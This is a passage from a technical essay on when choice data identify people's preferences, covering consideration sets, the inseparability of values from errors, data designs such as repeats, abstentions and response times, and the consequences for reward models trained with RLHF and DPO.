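They applied this to the deductibles that households chose for car insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. A household with a low deductible may be very averse to risk, or it may never have received a quote for a higher one. The choices were consistent with expected utility theory and low average risk aversion, with at least a quarter of households effectively neutral towards risk. But the model can explain the choices of more than three in four households only if they considered just some of the deductibles. Some earlier studies,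 which assumed that households considered every deductible, had estimated implausibly high risk aversion. The three-in-four figure depends on expected utility theory, and a different theory of risk might explain some of these choices even if households had considered every deductible.

Repeated choices by the same person can further narrow down which options that person considers. Someone who buys cereal brands one, two and one again probably considers only those two. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) proves that three or more choices per person can identify how common each consideration set is and how people choose from it. The result requires that each person's set stay the same, that their choices from it be independent of one another, and that the choice probabilities from one set not be a weighted sum of those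 from others.

They also assume that people choose every option they consider with positive probability. This largely assumes away the problem of telling dislike from inattention. If someone looks at a brand every week and always rejects it, the model counts the brand as unconsidered.

Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use price changes to separate utility from consideration in a class of models that includes logit and probit. In a logit model where everyone considers every option and price has the same weight for each, demand for the bus changes with the train fare at the same rate as demand for the train changes with the bus fare. The method relies on departures from this symmetry, which Aguiar and Kashaev note can be absent in Manzini and Mariotti's model.

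*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which pooled choices from a single menu can reveal how many people of each type there are. The condition is that the analyst can pair each type with a different option that it might choose. Suppose some customers always stay with their current insurer and others compare offers. The condition holds, because we can pair the first group with staying and the second with switching. But if 20% of customers switch, perhaps 20% compare offers and all of them switch, or 40% compare offers and half of them switch. To calculate the shares, the analyst must know how often people who compare offers prefer a new insurer.

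### Menus chosen to suit the chooser

An analyst who knows exactly which options people considered can still get their utilities wrong if the menus depended on their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues show how this happens with hotel bookings. If a website offers each traveller hotels in the area and with the star rating they want, the hotels on a menu differ mainly in price. Travellers then pick the cheapest, and a model fitted to their choices overestimates how much they care about price.

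Pooled choice probabilities are reliable if everyone has the same preferences or if menus don't depend on the chooser. When neither holds, the analyst can try to undo the selection by weighting each choice by one over the probability that such a person sees that menu. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and fish, dog people are three quarters of the population but only half of those who see {cat, dog}. Each dog person had a one-in-four chance of seeing that menu and each cat person a three-in-four chance, so each dog person's choice gets three times the weight of a cat person's. The weighted share choosing a dog is 62.5%, as it would be if everyone saw the menu.

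When Tomlinson and colleagues weighted Expedia bookings in this way, the estimated dislike of high prices fell sharply in all four models. The other options on the menu still appeared to affect how much people cared about price, but less than before. Weighting raised the log-likelihood of the simplest model by about 52,800, from −839,499 to −786,653, while adding both context effects and travellers' characteristics to the unweighted model raised it by about 3,500.

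Tomlinson and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the choices fit utility maximization better after the correction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weighted figure estimates how well the model would predict choices from random menus, and nobody observed these travellers choosing from such menus. Random menus would contain more plainly unsuitable hotels, which alone might make the choices easier to predict.

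Weighting also requires that every kind of chooser have some chance of seeing every menu, and that the recorded characteristics capture everything about the chooser that influenced the menu. The second condition is plausible if an algorithm built the menu from the same records, but much less plausible if people found the options by browsing. The alternative is to include the characteristics in the utility function, but then they must capture all the differences in taste. The number of children someone is travelling with, for example, does not capture them all.

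### Values and errors that change together

Suppose next that people notice every option and that menus are assigned at random. To infer values from choices, the observer still needs to know how well people choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any values, some planner turns those values into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce the behaviour.

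Their paper gives three extreme ways of dividing up the same behaviour. Applied to our commuter, whose choices follow the logit model with weights of 6, 3 and 1, they look like this:

| Reading | Value of train, bus, bicycle | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with noise | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | Probabilities proportional to exp(value) |
| Anti-rational | −1.79, −1.10, 0 | Probabilities proportional to exp(−value) |
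| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Weights of 6, 3 and 1, whatever the values |

A commuter who regularly takes the train may love it, hate it and reliably choose against their own interests, or take it out of habit without caring. All three explanations predict the same choices from every set of options. The logit model rules out the second only by assuming that sensitivity to utility is positive, meaning that raising an option's utility makes it more likely to be chosen.

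This ambiguity is worse than an unknown constant or unit, because it affects which option is best. Observing choices from more menus doesn't resolve it, since each rule applies to all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system acts on someone's behalf without assumptions about the planner, then whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

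In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has a pair of tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet we couldn't identify which one Alice had from her call alone. We would need to know how she reached her decision.

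### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right reading

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the anti-rational commuter is a contrived explanation. They measure simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

A preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The shortest program for a person's true values and true planner produces the person's behaviour by running the planner on the values. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into the indifferent reading ("ignore the values and do this") or the rational one ("value doing this at 1 and anything else at 0, then maximize"), so the programs for both readings are at most slightly longer than the true one. The opposite of the true reading adds only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner.

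Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true reading is probably much more complex than the extreme ones. It has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Their support is mostly qualitative. They point to disagreement between and within cultures about what counts as rational, and to the long failure to find a simple method for separating values from errors. But the argument against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it only requires the true reading and the extreme ones to be nearly equal in complexity.

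The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true reading takes a single character, but they would have to put the answer into the language by hand. Penalizing long running times doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of the values alone or the planner alone doesn't remove it either, because the indifferent reading has the simplest possible values and the rational reading has a very simple planner.

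### An option's own value and its context

In the context-dependent model, the other options on the menu raise or lower each option's utility. An analyst might hope to use this model to separate values from errors, treating an option's own value v(x) as what the person really wants and the context terms v(x | z) as distortions.

But choices don't determine this split. For each option z, we can add any number k_z to z's own value and to its effect on every other option. On any menu, every option's utility then rises by the same amount, the sum of k over the menu, so no choice probability changes. Seshadri and colleagues could therefore fold the own values into the context terms by setting u_xz = v(x | z) − v(z).

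All three of these descriptions fit the commuter:

| Own value of train, bus, bicycle | Effect of the train on each other option | Effect of the bus on each other option |
|---|---|---|
| 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.79 | −1.10 |
| −1.79, −1.10, 0 | −3.58 | −2.20 |

An analyst who treated context effects as errors and removed them would recommend the train on the first description and the bicycle on the third. On the second, it wouldn't matter which the commuter took.

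Before that step, Seshadri and colleagues make the split unique by requiring each option's effects on the others to add up to zero. For this commuter, that selects the first description. The convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show which part of the behaviour is a mistake. In the soft drink example, Pepsi's arrival shifts the log-odds of Coke against 7-Up by 3.9. Pepsi might lower Coke's utility by 3.9, or it might raise 7-Up's by 3.9 and its own value might be 3.9 higher. The convention splits the shift between the two drinks, and may split it differently if the list of drinks gets longer.

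Labels such as "bestseller" are easier to study because a shop can show the same products with and without them. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, model a label as adding a non-negative amount to a product's utility. In their version of the logit model, choices with up to two products labelled at a time identify the exponentials of the labelled and unlabelled utilities up to a common factor.

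They also show that the idea can be tested without assuming the logit form. Suppose 70% of people choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. Each label alone draws 25% of people away from a. If labels only raise the utility of the labelled product, anyone who leaves a when both b and c have labels would also leave for at least one of them alone. At most 50% can therefore leave, so at least 20% must still choose a, and the observed 10% refutes the model.

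The boost from "bestseller" may be an error, since the label may be a gimmick, but the label may also tell a customer something useful about the product.

### Assuming that people sometimes choose well

Armstrong and Mindermann think a few assumptions about values and planners might be enough for learning people's values. They call these assumptions normative because we can't learn them from observation. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

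One such assumption is that people choose better with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The paper first assumes that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks to zero. A system that copies the viewer's last choice then loses at most about as much as the viewer does. But the system may learn only which option is best, because someone who values three genres at 1, 0.9 and 0 and someone who values them at 1, 0 and 0 can both end up choosing the first every time.

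The system can learn more if the viewer's choices settle into a logit pattern with a known sensitivity, because the long-run shares then reveal the differences in value between all the options. In both cases, the assumption that experience moves choices towards the person's values rules out the anti-rational viewer. This assumption is believable for films, but much less so for choosing a career or a pension, where people get few attempts and slow feedback.

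Researchers can also study people's errors in tasks where the goal is known. If they pay people to pick the longer of two lines, they can use the mistakes to infer the rule by which people turn a goal into choices. They can then apply that rule to choices where the values are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar attempt, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

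This approach requires the researcher to be right about the goal, and Alice's example shows that the researcher can be wrong even in poker, where the goal seems known. It also assumes that people make the same errors in other tasks. Someone who picks the longer line 95% of the time may still choose badly between two mortgages, where the costs are harder to see and the temptation to stop reading is stronger.

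### Regret and return

In some training methods for AI agents, people are given two options, each a short clip of behaviour, and pick the better one. The developer wants to infer from these choices a reward for every step the agent might take. Whether the choices identify those rewards depends on how the developer thinks people judge clips.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models. Both use the logit form. In the partial return model, the utility of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it. In the regret model, it is minus the clip's regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

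regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose an agent is ten steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the return model predicts an even split. The first clip has zero regret. The second has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will go to the first clip.

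The return model can fail to identify a suitable reward function when the time an agent takes to finish its task can vary. If each step costs 1, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice between clips of equal length, because both gain the same amount. But each step now earns 1, so the best plan is to wander and never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that the return model can also fail when choices contain no noise, or when each clip shows only one step, which gives no information about how much weight to give later rewards. Under the regret model, choices between all possible clips identify a reward function with the same best plans as the true one.

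The developer could show people the same clips in both cases. The regret model lets the developer infer more from their choices because it assumes that people can recognize the best way to behave, which is less likely when the task is beyond their expertise. It also assumes they judge decisions by quality rather than luck, so they would mark down an agent for buying a lottery ticket even if the ticket won.

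Identifiability is not evidence that a model is true, but Knox and colleagues also tested their regret model on people. In a simulated grid world, it predicted human choices better than the return model did, and agents trained with it usually behaved more as people wanted than agents trained with the return model. These results support the regret model for tasks like this one, though people may find it much harder to spot the best behaviour in a more complicated world.

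*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by partial return. The fitted "reward" for an action is then its optimal advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this may explain why agents trained under the wrong model can still perform well. But it could cause problems if the world changes. If turning left was a mistake only because the road on the right was quicker, the agent will still avoid turning left after that road has closed.

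*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also describes experiments that train or prompt people to judge clips the way the developer's model assumes. This could make the inference more reliable for those clips, but it wouldn't show how the same people choose without instruction. The instructions might also change which answer people give, as well as how consistently they give it.

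### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model can lead to wrong inferences about people's rewards when those people are mistaken about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A developer who knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows it too, will infer that the person attaches a large reward to being on the left.

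Marklund and Van Roy propose a model in which the utility of a clip is its bootstrapped return, the sum of the rewards within it plus the person's forecast of the rewards to come. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The person expects a further reward of 9 after one step to the left and 6 after two steps to the right, so the clips score 8 and 4. Under this model, the person chooses left because of the forecast of 9. The developer can discard that forecast and keep the reward of −1 per step. The model also works for people who judge only what the clip shows, because their forecast is the same everywhere.

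For this to work, the choices must cover clips with different lengths and starting points. If every pair of clips starts in the same place, part of the reward can move into the forecast without changing any choice. For example, if each action has only one possible outcome, we can add 5 to the reward for any step that enters a particular square, subtract 5 from the reward for any step that leaves it, and lower the forecast for that square by 5. These changes cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the clip starts.

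Marklund and Van Roy prove that their model recovers the person's goals if two axioms hold. One is that a reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures. The other is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first clip to the future they imagine following the second. The imagined future can be very inaccurate, provided the starting position has no lasting effect on that future.

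The second axiom rules out the anti-rational reading. It allows people to be wrong about what will happen, but not to choose against their own goals given what they believe. That seems to fit someone who has misunderstood a grid, but it doesn't fit a smoker who knows the risks, wants to stop and buys another packet. Under a model that attributes every mistake to false beliefs, that purchase would have to count as evidence of what the smoker wants.

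## Choosing data that remove a given ambiguity

Choices from menus can't show whether the smoker wants the cigarettes or buys them despite wanting to stop. The analyst can remove many of the other ambiguities described so far by adding the right kind of question, and can often work out which question to add before collecting any answers.

### A procedure for designing the questions

When log-odds are weighted sums of a model's parameters, the procedure has four steps:

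1. State the model and build its design matrix for the planned menus.
2. Compute the null space, which contains the changes in parameters that no planned menu would reveal.
3. List the quantities that matter and find out which of those changes would alter them. Ignore the rest.
4. For each harmful change, add a question whose answer depends on it, then compute the null space again.

In the first section, choices between train and bus couldn't separate the commuter's dislike of each minute from that of each pound. This doesn't matter for predicting choices between those two, but it leaves the value of an hour unknown, so an analyst who wants that value should add the bicycle to the options. Another thousand choices between train and bus would not help, because they only repeat rows of the design matrix, and Seshadri and colleagues point out that repeated rows don't change its rank.

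If the harmful changes span k dimensions, the analyst needs at least k new independent log-odds. Recomputing the null space matters because two new questions may each detect either of two changes alone and still both miss some combination of them.

In some models, such as the one with correlated normal utilities, the log-odds aren't linear in the parameters. For these models, the analyst can run the same check on the derivatives of the choice probabilities at plausible parameter values. Passing the check rules out only rival parameter values near the ones tested.

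### Adding pairs to triples

Suppose a survey includes every menu of three options, and the analyst uses the context-dependent model. Choices from these menus leave one number a_x per option undetermined, and changing these numbers shifts the log-odds in the pair {x, y} by −(a_x − a_y). Adding that pair to the survey therefore determines a_x − a_y.

The analyst needs only n − 1 of the pairs, as long as they connect all the options without forming a loop (in other words, they form a tree). With four options, for example, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} are enough. The four triples give a design matrix of rank 8, and these three pairs raise the rank to 11, which is the 4 × 3 − 1 the model requires.

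The analyst can skip more choice sets as the number of options grows. With 20 options, 19 pairs are enough in place of all 190. Most of the 1,140 triples are also redundant, because together they have a rank of only 360. Each triple supplies two log-odds, so the analyst needs at least 180 triples. No more than 360 are needed, because the analyst can go through the list and keep only the triples that raise the rank.

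The analyst can shorten the survey further by listing the quantities that matter. If they only want to know how a third option affects the choice between options 1 and 2, the undetectable change matters only through a_1 − a_2, so the survey needs to include only the pair {1, 2}.

With four options, the full menu could replace the three pairs. It shifts each log-odds by a_x − a_y and supplies three log-odds at once. If choices are roughly even, 110 choices from the full menu measure the log-odds between any two options as precisely as 55 choices from each pair do within that pair. People would read 440 options instead of 330, but the estimates for options that were never paired would be better.

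Seshadri and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected squared error that is inversely proportional to the number of choices, with a constant that depends on the design matrix. A chain of pairs is again a poor design, because errors accumulate along it. If every pair instead includes option 1, any estimate of a_x − a_y combines the errors of at most two pairs.

Fitting eleven parameters to eleven log-odds leaves no data to test the model. All the menus that can be formed from four options supply 17 log-odds in total, so the other six could be inconsistent with the model. The smallest first step is to add a fourth pair, such as {2, 3}.

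### Asking the same person twice

Adding menus doesn't help when the ambiguity comes from pooling people's answers. Suppose a survey asks many people, once each, whether answer A or answer B is better, and they split 50:50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that three very different populations fit this result:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would abstain if allowed |
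|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A or B at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference, so all toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Mixtures of the three also fit. A lopsided split is ambiguous too. If 70% choose A, everyone may lean towards A and choose it 70% of the time. Alternatively, 70% may always choose A and 30% always choose B, or 40% may prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin.

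Asking the same people again separates stable division from the other two cases. Let a choice of A count as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m be the average answer a person would give if asked many times. If each person's two answers are independent of each other, their product averages m² for that person, so the average product across the population is the average of m². Subtracting the square of the population's average answer leaves the variance of m between people, which is the stable disagreement. This difference is the covariance of the two answers across people, so the analyst can compute it without knowing anyone's m.

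Stable disagreement also equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If those rates are 50% and 30%, stable disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, on a scale where 1 means a population split into two equal groups whose members never change their answers.

With an even split and little stable disagreement, asking 100 people twice gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish two fixed camps from random answers, but not to detect a small minority with firm views. Saravanan and colleagues note that stable disagreement could also come from people reading the task differently, rather than from a difference in values.

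### Letting people abstain

Repeated answers can't distinguish people who waver from people who don't care, because both answer as if tossing a coin. An "abstain" option separates them if people choose it exactly when they have no strict preference. The share who abstain is then the share of answers that a forced choice would have turned into coin tosses. Abstentions alone can't measure stable disagreement, so telling all three populations apart requires both repeated answers and the option to abstain.

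The result assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either answer when forced to choose. Suppose they always choose the answer listed first. If 40% prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% have no preference, A gets 70% of the choices when it is listed first, and forced choices no longer reveal even how far the people with preferences favour A. Showing the two answers in random order makes people without a preference equally likely to choose either one, if position is the only source of the bias.

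One button also combines several reasons for not choosing. A person may press it because the answers seem equally good, or because they can't compare a kind answer with an accurate one. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button identifies only the total share of people who don't choose, while separate buttons identify the share who give each reason. If the same people can abstain on two occasions, the covariances also show whether some people abstain habitually and whether those people lean towards A or B.

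All their experiments are synthetic. In one, they simulated three groups of questions with the same forced-choice shares: one with mostly random disagreement, one with stable disagreement and one with many missing preferences. A rule that used only those shares classified the questions little better than chance, and only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three groups. Because the simulated answers came from the constructions in the proofs, the experiment confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about when real people abstain.

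### How many repeats identify average utility

Data with one choice per person can misidentify which option has the higher average utility in a population. Suppose 70% of people have log-odds of 1 in favour of A and 30% have log-odds of 3 in favour of B. If everyone's choices are equally noisy, B has the higher average utility, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 is greater than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. But A gets 53% of the choices, because a person's probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%, however strongly they prefer it.

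Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each person must repeat a comparison to avoid this mistake. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, their log-odds are an infinite sum:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p³ is the probability that the person chooses A three times in a row. With d repeats per person, the analyst can estimate the population average of each of the first d terms, but not of the later ones. In the example, A is still ahead on average with the first seven terms, but B is ahead with eight.

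No fixed number d of answers per person identifies average utility exactly, because two populations can match on everything those answers would reveal and still differ in average utility. The largest possible difference shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers per person needed to rank the options grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

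A poor method needs far more. Suppose the analyst knows that utility differences lie between −1 and 1, estimates each person's difference within those limits and averages the results. For someone whose true difference is 1, errors can only go downwards, so the average is biased. The number of repeats then grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao remove most of this bias with a correction whose average equals the first d terms of the sum. For a simulated population with strongly opposed tastes, these were the smallest numbers of repeats they tested that put five options in the right order, given unlimited people:

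| Smallest gap in average utility | Averaging limited estimates | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 |

Another of their methods stops asking at a random point and gives more weight to the long runs that remain. It needed up to 12 repeats for the smallest gap, but only 2.24 on average.

Repeats may matter less for ordinary data than one would expect from these numbers. Aiyer and Shao also built a population from votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups and fitted separate scores to each. With the actual mix of prompts, one comparison was enough to rank five models correctly. Simple averaging needed 96 repeats, and the corrected version four, only when they shifted the mix heavily towards the hardest case. However, fitting one set of scores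 per group hides differences between people who send similar prompts, and those differences could make the problem harder.

The proofs assume that everyone's choices have the same known sensitivity to utility and that repeated answers are independent. Existing datasets rarely contain repeated answers. An Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all comparisons.

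### Recording how long people take

Response times can reveal the strength of a preference from a single answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, with a steady drift v equal to A's utility minus B's. The person chooses A when the leaning reaches b and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so without the response times the analyst has an ordinary logit model.

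Response times can distinguish populations with the same choice shares. When a person decides, their leaning is b·tanh(bv) on average. This average also equals v times the average response time, so the average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v. If b is 1, an indifferent person takes one unit of time on average, while someone with a drift of 2 or −2 takes 0.48 units and picks their favourite 98% of the time. A population split equally between drifts of 2 and −2 chooses each option half the time, as an indifferent population does, but answers about twice as fast.

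To estimate average utility, Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight that depends on its response time, positive for A and negative for B. The weights are large for fast choices and near zero for slow ones. They derive the only smooth weighting whose average equals v for every possible v. Averaging the weights over a population then gives the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The weights depend on b, which the analyst can estimate from how rarely people answer almost instantly.

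One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay. It estimated the average weights that people placed on reward and delay from pooled data that didn't identify who made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the estimate based on response times pointed within about 3.6 degrees of the target, a modest improvement over the roughly 6.5 degrees for a logit model fitted to the choices alone. The target was an average of logit estimates for each person, so the test doesn't show whether response times make utilities comparable between people.

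That comparability depends on assuming that everyone has the same b. A cautious person with a high b takes longer than a hasty person with the same utilities. If b varies, the estimate of b approaches the lowest value in the population, and the weights are wrong for everyone with a higher b. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for observable groups, such as people using different interfaces.

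Reading time causes a further problem. An extension of the method handles a delay that is the same for everyone, but not delays that vary from person to person. This limitation matters more for AI training data than for choices between two sums of money, because annotators who compare two long chatbot answers may spend most of their time reading, and may read at different speeds.

### Linking choices from different menus

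Average utility doesn't show which tastes go together. In Fishburn's example, straw polls on every menu couldn't show how many voters are suburban commuters, who prefer rail to buses and bike lanes to congestion pricing. The city could ask the same voters both questions and count how many give both answers. If the true share is 40%, asking 200 randomly chosen voters gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Polls that don't link each voter's answers would still leave a range from 25% to 62.5%, however many voters they included.

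A full ranking records all of one person's choices between pairs of options, so full rankings show directly how many people give each ranking. If an analyst breaks the rankings into pairs and pools them, the data no longer show which choices came from the same person.

A single ranking from each person still can't show whether that person would give the same ranking tomorrow. A thousand people with fixed but different rankings and a thousand people who each draw a ranking at random could produce identical records. Asking some of the people to rank the options again would distinguish the two groups, for the same reason that repeating a choice between A and B does.

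Linked choices also distinguish Lin's two populations, whose pooled choices match on every menu of lotteries. More generally, an analyst who knows the frequency of every combination of choices from any number of menus can identify the distribution of preferences, whether or not people maximize expected utility.

Lin considers it far-fetched that anyone would have so much data, and finds a case that requires less. Under weighted utility with three prizes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle, and a person's indifference lines all meet at one point outside it. Two indifferences locate that point, and one strict preference shows which direction around it leads to better lotteries. So linked choices from three pairs of lotteries at a time are enough, provided the analyst has them for every possible set of three pairs.

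### Assumptions that the added data still require

No added question removes an ambiguity without some assumption about how people answer it.

| Ambiguity | Data to add | Assumption still required |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise context effects after all triples | Pairs that form a tree, or the full menu | Two options have no joint effect beyond their separate ones |
| Stable disagreement or random answers | The same question again to the same people | The two answers are independent, given the person |
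| Hidden lack of preference | An "abstain" button | People press it only when they have no strict preference |
| Average utility in a mixed population | Several repeats per person | Everyone has the same known sensitivity |
| The same, with one answer per person | Response times | Everyone has the same b, and reading times don't vary |
| Which tastes go together | Full rankings or linked choices | Preferences stay the same from one question to the next |

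### Fatigue, memory and larger menus

Repeated answers are independent only if people decide afresh each time. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may copy it to seem consistent. If everybody's preferences are random but 30% of people copy their first answer, the covariance is 0.3, and the analyst wrongly infers stable disagreement. Waiting longer between questions weakens memory but gives people time to change their minds. Suppose a population is evenly divided and each person has a firm preference when asked. If 10% switch sides between the two questions, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8.

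This assumption is much less plausible for twelve repeats of one comparison than for two. An annotator who sees the same two answers for the fifth time will probably recognize them, and if they copy their earlier choice each time, the repeated choices will look like a very strong preference. Varying the options while keeping the same features avoids this problem, but then the analyst must assume that utility depends only on those features.

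Larger menus supply more log-odds per choice, but they take longer to read, and people may skip some of the options. Suppose an annotator reads three of ten answers, chosen at random, and picks the best. Their clear favourite then wins only 30% of the time, and a logit model would understate how strongly they prefer it. Full rankings carry a similar risk if people order the top few answers carefully and the rest carelessly.

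Analysts can limit this burden by collecting the extra data from a random subset of people and questions. Saravanan and colleagues likewise describe anonymous choices as the main source of data and repeats as a smaller calibration set. The subset has to be random, because people who volunteer to answer everything twice may have firmer views than those who don't.

The order of the questions also matters. Suppose four options have fixed utilities and no context effects, and a survey shows all the triples first and the pairs last. If fatigue makes people's choices noisier, halving their log-odds by the time they reach the pairs, the context-dependent model fits the results perfectly. In that model, the weaker preferences are an effect of the smaller menus, and the predicted log-odds on the full menu are one and a half times as large as on the triples. Mixing pairs and triples in random order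 prevents fatigue from being mistaken for an effect of menu size.

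## What a system trained on choices inherits

An AI developer usually wants utilities in order to train a system, and many different utilities would produce the same system. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider ambiguity about the reward function harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

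### From choices to a trained system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to people's choices among a language model's answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability after adjustment. The adjustment maximizes

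average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. For each prompt, the best probabilities are

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes them add up to one.

Adding c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x multiplies every exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), so π doesn't change. If a model can't reach the best probabilities, the addition still doesn't favour one way of answering over another, because the model's average reward on that prompt rises by exactly c(x) whatever it does. The thousands of undetermined constants in a reward model are therefore harmless when the developer only wants good answers to each prompt.

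*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the log-odds of choosing y over z are

β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) − β ln(π(z | x)/π₀(z | x))

DPO adjusts the language model until these log-odds fit people's choices, and the prompt's constant never appears.

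The unit of reward doesn't cancel in the same way. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The adjusted model then favours the better answer by e², or about 7.4 to one. Doubling the rewards raises the ratio to about 55 to one. A developer can compensate by doubling β, but a single β can't correct for a unit that differs between prompts. If annotators are more consistent about code than about poems, the fitted rewards for code will be further apart, and training will change the model's code more than its poems even if people care equally about both.

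### Selecting across prompts and applying a threshold

Developers also use reward models to pick the best answers from a large pool that covers many prompts. Here, adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change the selection. Raising those scores by 3, for example, can bring all of that prompt's answers into the selection and push out answers to other prompts.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with 378 prompts and four answers to each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the answers, and the 30% that each model scored highest had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The study then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but lowered the average rating of the selected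 answers by 0.07 to 0.33.

The constants therefore carried useful information. This is surprising for the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, which lost 0.15 to 0.33 even though those choices give no information about the constants. The information must have come from how the networks generalize. Perhaps the qualities that make one answer better than another for the same prompt also vary between prompts. The choices don't guarantee this, so a developer who needs to compare answers to different prompts should test those comparisons against ratings.

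Ratings can also supply the missing information during training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models to match each prompt's average rating and others to match only the rating differences within a prompt. For the larger of two model sizes, matching the averages raised the rating of the selected answers by 0.12. The models trained only on differences ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so someone using a standard benchmark would have picked the worse model for this job.

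Another remedy is to let annotators compare answers to different prompts, if they can apply one standard to both. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this can also make the labels more accurate, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

A threshold raises a similar problem. A system might generate 32 answers and show the one with the highest reward, even if all 32 are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add "reject all" to each menu and set its reward to zero. An answer's reward is then its log-odds against rejection:

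| Share of choices | Answer A | Answer B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
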